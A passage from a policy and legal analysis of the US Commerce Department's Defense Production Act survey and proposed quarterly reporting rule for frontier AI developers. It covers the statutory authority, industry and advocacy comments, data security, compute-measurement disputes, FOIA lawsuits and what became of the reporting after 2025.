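Mehra accepts that the words of section 705 are broad but doubts that a court would consider only the words. She points to the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* and which makes judges hesitate to read a statute as giving an agency a power of great economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly done so. She also cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, in which the Court refused to let Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War.

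Neither case fits the survey well. Truman had no statute that authorized the seizure, whereas Biden relied on one that explicitly mentions industry studies. The survey also imposed no economy-wide rule. BIS estimated in September that even quarterly reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Mehra had no cost figures. She acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations rather than executive orders. A critic could still argue that government oversight of frontier AI is a question of great political significance, even if the reporting takes little time.

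Her more useful test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals case about an order by President Bill Clinton. She reads the case as requiring a president to show a clear link between his order and the purposes of the statute he cites. The questions about security, planned models and clusters would probably have met that standard. A judge might have been more skeptical of some red-team questions, such as the one about using software "to influence real or virtual events".

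Mehra concedes that courts would probably defer to President Donald Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, the government can use the DPA to question AI developers, and the dispute is about which questions it may ask and for what purposes. Many of the questions Biden ordered would qualify.

### One survey or permanent reporting

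BIS had a stronger legal case for a single survey than for quarterly reports. Its earlier assessments had described an industry at a particular time and then ended, and BIS could defend the January survey as another of these, whatever it planned to do next. In September it proposed to collect information indefinitely and to ask questions that "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Defining the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance is harder when the agency can keep changing the questions.

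Bullock nevertheless thinks permanent reporting would have been lawful, because nothing in the DPA requires a survey to end. The wording supports him, since section 705 lets the president act by regulation and require companies to keep records and submit reports. BIS already collected information every year on the industrial compensation that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. But Congress had provided for this collection in a separate section of the DPA, so a company could have argued that Congress writes a specific provision when it wants a permanent collection.

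No company seems to have made that argument in court. As of July 2024, before BIS proposed its rule, Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit challenging the reporting. In October, Bullock said that any challenge would probably have to come from a developer required to report, so the attorneys general and the advocacy groups were poorly placed to sue. The leading developers that commented on the proposed rule asked for changes, but none objected to mandatory reporting itself.

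## What the survey achieved and what became of it

### The answers and the questions

At least some companies answered the January 2024 survey. In its September proposal in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey and offered lighter duties to companies that had "already submitted complete information". It did not say how many companies had answered, or whether any had refused, answered late or left questions blank. Neither BIS nor Raimondo appears to have supplied those details elsewhere.

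The best clues to the survey's questions come from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies. In October it asked BIS to revise several parts of the survey, mentioning a set of benchmarks (standard tests of a model's general performance), the concept of a "pause" in developing or releasing a model, and the role of outside evaluators. BIS had listed none of these topics in its proposal, so SIIA had probably heard about them from members that received the January questionnaire. SIIA also wanted BIS to accept more open-ended answers, which suggests that companies had to choose from fixed options or reply briefly.

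If SIIA was describing the January form, BIS asked for more than the red-team results that Biden's order listed. Benchmark scores would have helped officials compare developers. A question about pausing could have shown whether a company had decided in advance what to do if a test went badly. SIIA thought asking whether a company had the right safeguards in place was often more useful, and noted that some safeguards belong in the application built around a model.

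### What the government did with the answers

There is no public evidence that the survey answers changed a government decision. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposed rule on 9 September, it quoted Raimondo, Estevez and Rozman-Kendler on the benefits of future reporting. Raimondo said the rule "would help us keep pace with new developments". None of the three mentioned anything BIS had learned from the survey.

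The proposal may have been a result of the survey. BIS changed the networking threshold for clusters and specified how to count operations, so someone had evidently studied how companies build and describe their machines. BIS could have learned this from the companies' answers, but it did not say so.

Confidentiality only partly explains the silence. In the same month, BIS began another DPA survey, on how companies buy older types of semiconductor, and later published a report on its findings, including how far American industries such as telecommunications and medical devices relied on Chinese-made chips. An agency can combine answers from many chip buyers without exposing any of them, but even an average of answers from a handful of AI developers might have revealed a competitor's plans. BIS could still have published the number of replies to the AI survey.

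### The attempt to obtain the records

On 14 November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request with the Commerce Department for records showing the legal authority behind section 4.2. It also asked for emails about AI and the DPA from Raimondo, her deputy Don Graves and other officials, along with unpublished memoranda and guidance on AI. It sent a second request to NIST, mainly about the founding of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new center for AI testing.

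Commerce acknowledged the request the next day and gave itself ten extra working days. It declined to search the records of the unnamed staff responsible for section 4.2 unless the foundation supplied their names or job titles. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024), NIST's deadline passed on 13 December and Commerce's on 28 December, and neither agency had made a decision or released anything. The foundation sued both on 10 January 2024 in the federal district court in Washington (No. 24-0091).

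The Americans for Prosperity Foundation announced the lawsuit on 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued the survey. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation's analyst Thomas Kimbrell said it was "unclear what the administration's end game is here". The outcome of the case is unclear, and no records from it appear to be public. In October, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, warning of red tape and risks to proprietary information. It did not mention any documents obtained through the lawsuit.

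Even a complete victory would probably not have given the foundation the companies' answers. FOIA exempts information that another law forbids an agency to disclose, and section 705(d) forbids disclosing confidential survey answers. The foundation had a better chance of getting the emails. It had asked for records up to the day Commerce began its search, so a late search could have turned up messages about how BIS chose the recipients and wrote the questions.

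### From one survey to quarterly reports

A single survey could not meet Biden's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis". The answers went out of date whenever a company changed its plans, moved its model weights or finished another safety test. A developer that BIS had overlooked in January, or that started a large project in June, had no duty to report on its own initiative.

The proposed rule would have made companies identify themselves.

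| | January 2024 survey | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | Companies that received the survey | US citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and anyone in the United States, if they exceeded a threshold or planned to within six months |
| How often | Once | Every quarter |
| Time to answer BIS's questions | Set in BIS's letter, which is not public | 30 days |
| Networking speed of a reportable cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, under the order | Over 300 gigabits per second |
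| Location of the cluster's machines | A single data center, under the order | No explicit condition |

Companies would have emailed BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October. An April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent its questions, starting the 30-day period. A company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

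The higher networking speed would have excluded some clusters with slower connections, while the missing condition about location could have brought in machines spread across several buildings. But BIS still referred to "data center networking" and did not explain whether a company had to add neighboring sites together.

### The burden on companies

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. SIIA said its members' experience showed that quarterly reporting would take considerably longer. The other main industry response, CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, said that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work. Both associations wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions.

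Dividing by 15 gives the lowest possible average. If only five companies had reported, each would have spent 1,000 hours. But neither association offered an estimate, and even ten times SIIA's figure would be less than the work of two full-time employees. That is a small expense for a company able to train a model above the threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* made the same comparison and supported quarterly reports.

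CCIA made a better argument, that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would have produced up to 60 sets of answers a year, and BIS had asked Congress for only three new positions to carry out section 4.2. SIIA also warned that too much data could make the collection less useful.

Some of the reporting work was avoidable. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter. BIS promised in its introduction to the rule that a company with no changes could send a simple notification, but the rule's text allowed a short statement only when a company had no reportable activity. The associations were therefore right to ask for clearer wording.

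The developers' requests were modest. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

### The security of the data

The government asked for details that a foreign intelligence service would want, such as where companies kept their model weights and how they protected them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it.

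SIIA particularly objected to email. It described encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message, which fails if an intruder can read the recipient's inbox. It may have been describing how companies returned their January answers. BIS had proposed email for the quarterly notices and left the method for sending detailed answers to later instructions. SIIA recommended a secure portal, storage isolated from other systems and strict limits on what BIS collected. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

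The risk that the answers would be stolen was the most serious practical objection to the survey, because the legal penalties for leaking do not stop foreign hackers. BIS had recognized the problem by March, when it requested money for a secure collection system. It has not said publicly how it stored the January answers.

SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to clarify or guarantee that the reports would be exempt from FOIA. Section 705(d) already gave companies strong grounds for an exemption, so an explicit promise would mostly have reassured them.

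### Whether reporting favored large companies

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Raimondo on 1 July 2024. He asked mainly about the department's AI staff, but also complained that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" by requiring burdensome reports. But the established companies were the ones that had to report in 2024, so the reporting gave large developers no obvious advantage over small ones that year.

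Cruz's objection might have become stronger with time. As computing power gets cheaper, smaller companies can reach a fixed threshold, and BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow. But it also said the Secretary would update the thresholds, which could have kept smaller developers out. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, raised a related concern on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and asked BIS to adjust the reporting so that it did not put open-source AI at a disadvantage. For instance, questions about guarding model weights make little sense for a developer that publishes them.

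Cruz also worried that officials with ties to leading developers might receive secrets belonging to those developers' competitors. He named Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute, who had worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had worked at Google DeepMind. He offered no evidence that either man had seen survey answers. Still, BIS had not said who in the government could read them, and publishing a list of agencies with access would have addressed part of his concern.

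### How companies counted training compute

SIIA pointed out that companies use different methods to calculate training compute. Some count the arithmetic operations that training requires, while others estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. The two methods can give very different results if a company uses the chips' theoretical maximum speed.

Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10^25 operations, half the reporting threshold of 10^26, and the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. Multiplying the maximum speed by the training time gives 1.25 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Two companies could therefore train identical models and disagree about whether they had to report, if one used this method and the other counted the operations actually performed.

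According to SIIA, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed on proposed principles for measuring compute only after BIS had issued the January survey. SIIA and CCIA urged BIS to draw on those principles. CCIA also wanted a list of activities that did not count as training, because BIS had defined the term as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Adopting these suggestions would have made the reports easier to compare without requiring more information from companies.

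### Critics who wanted more

Other groups thought that the reports would arrive too late and depend too much on the companies' honesty. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability on 16 April could have waited until its July notice to report it, and would then have had another 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed that companies report unforeseen behavior within a week. Palisade Research's comment on the rule recommended a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense.

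The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, also wanted raw red-team data and information about the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest. In its example, 100 biologists tested whether a model made it easier to develop a weapon. The average improvement might be 10%, while ten biologists improved by 20% and another ten not at all. A company that reported only the average would hide the results that mattered most. The proposal did not clearly require companies to report the full range, and the order called only for "results".

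Palisade and the Future of Life Institute both wanted employees to have a confidential way to tell BIS if their company's report was misleading. Palisade also proposed quarterly interviews with staff, forecasts of when dangerous abilities might appear, and a summary that non-experts could understand. The Future of Life Institute proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chip makers and cloud providers. It also proposed that chips eventually include security features that could confirm their location. BIS could then have compared developers' answers with information from their suppliers.

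Some of this was possible under existing law. Section 705 lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, as BIS acknowledged in its proposal. BIS did not propose routine inspections or interviews, and there is no public sign that it used these powers to check the January answers. A chip registry would have gone much further, covering companies that neither trained large models nor owned a reportable cluster.

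### The end of the order

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but the proposal's topics and most of its thresholds came from the revoked order.

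The revocation did not repeal section 705 or BIS's general survey rules, so BIS could have questioned AI developers again. It seems to have turned to other industries instead. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes new assessments of munitions and of the chemicals used to make medicines, but none of AI. The report includes the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure on chip exports, among the Biden policies BIS was abandoning, but not the reporting proposal.

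No official appears to have said what happened to the companies' answers. Revoking Biden's order did not make them public, because their confidentiality came from section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act.

### Federal power over AI developers in 2026

According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Congress extended the DPA through September 2026. Anyone planning a new section 705 survey in December would first need to check that Congress had renewed the law again.

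In February 2026 the DPA became part of a much harsher dispute, over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the law unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I rather than section 705. He argued that Biden's reporting requirement had made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the DPA did not apply to AI at all, but stressed that a power to collect information does not settle whether the government can make a developer change its product.

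The government returned to examining frontier models that summer, this time through a voluntary framework. Trump ordered it on 2 June. On 1 August the White House said the framework was complete, but it would not disclose the contents or the participating companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models within 90 minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

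On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent BIS and other agencies a *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) for the text of the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind the framework. Almost three years earlier, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had asked Commerce for the legal authority behind Biden's reporting requirement. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) followed on 1 September and alleged that the government had built its new powers over AI models "almost entirely in secret".
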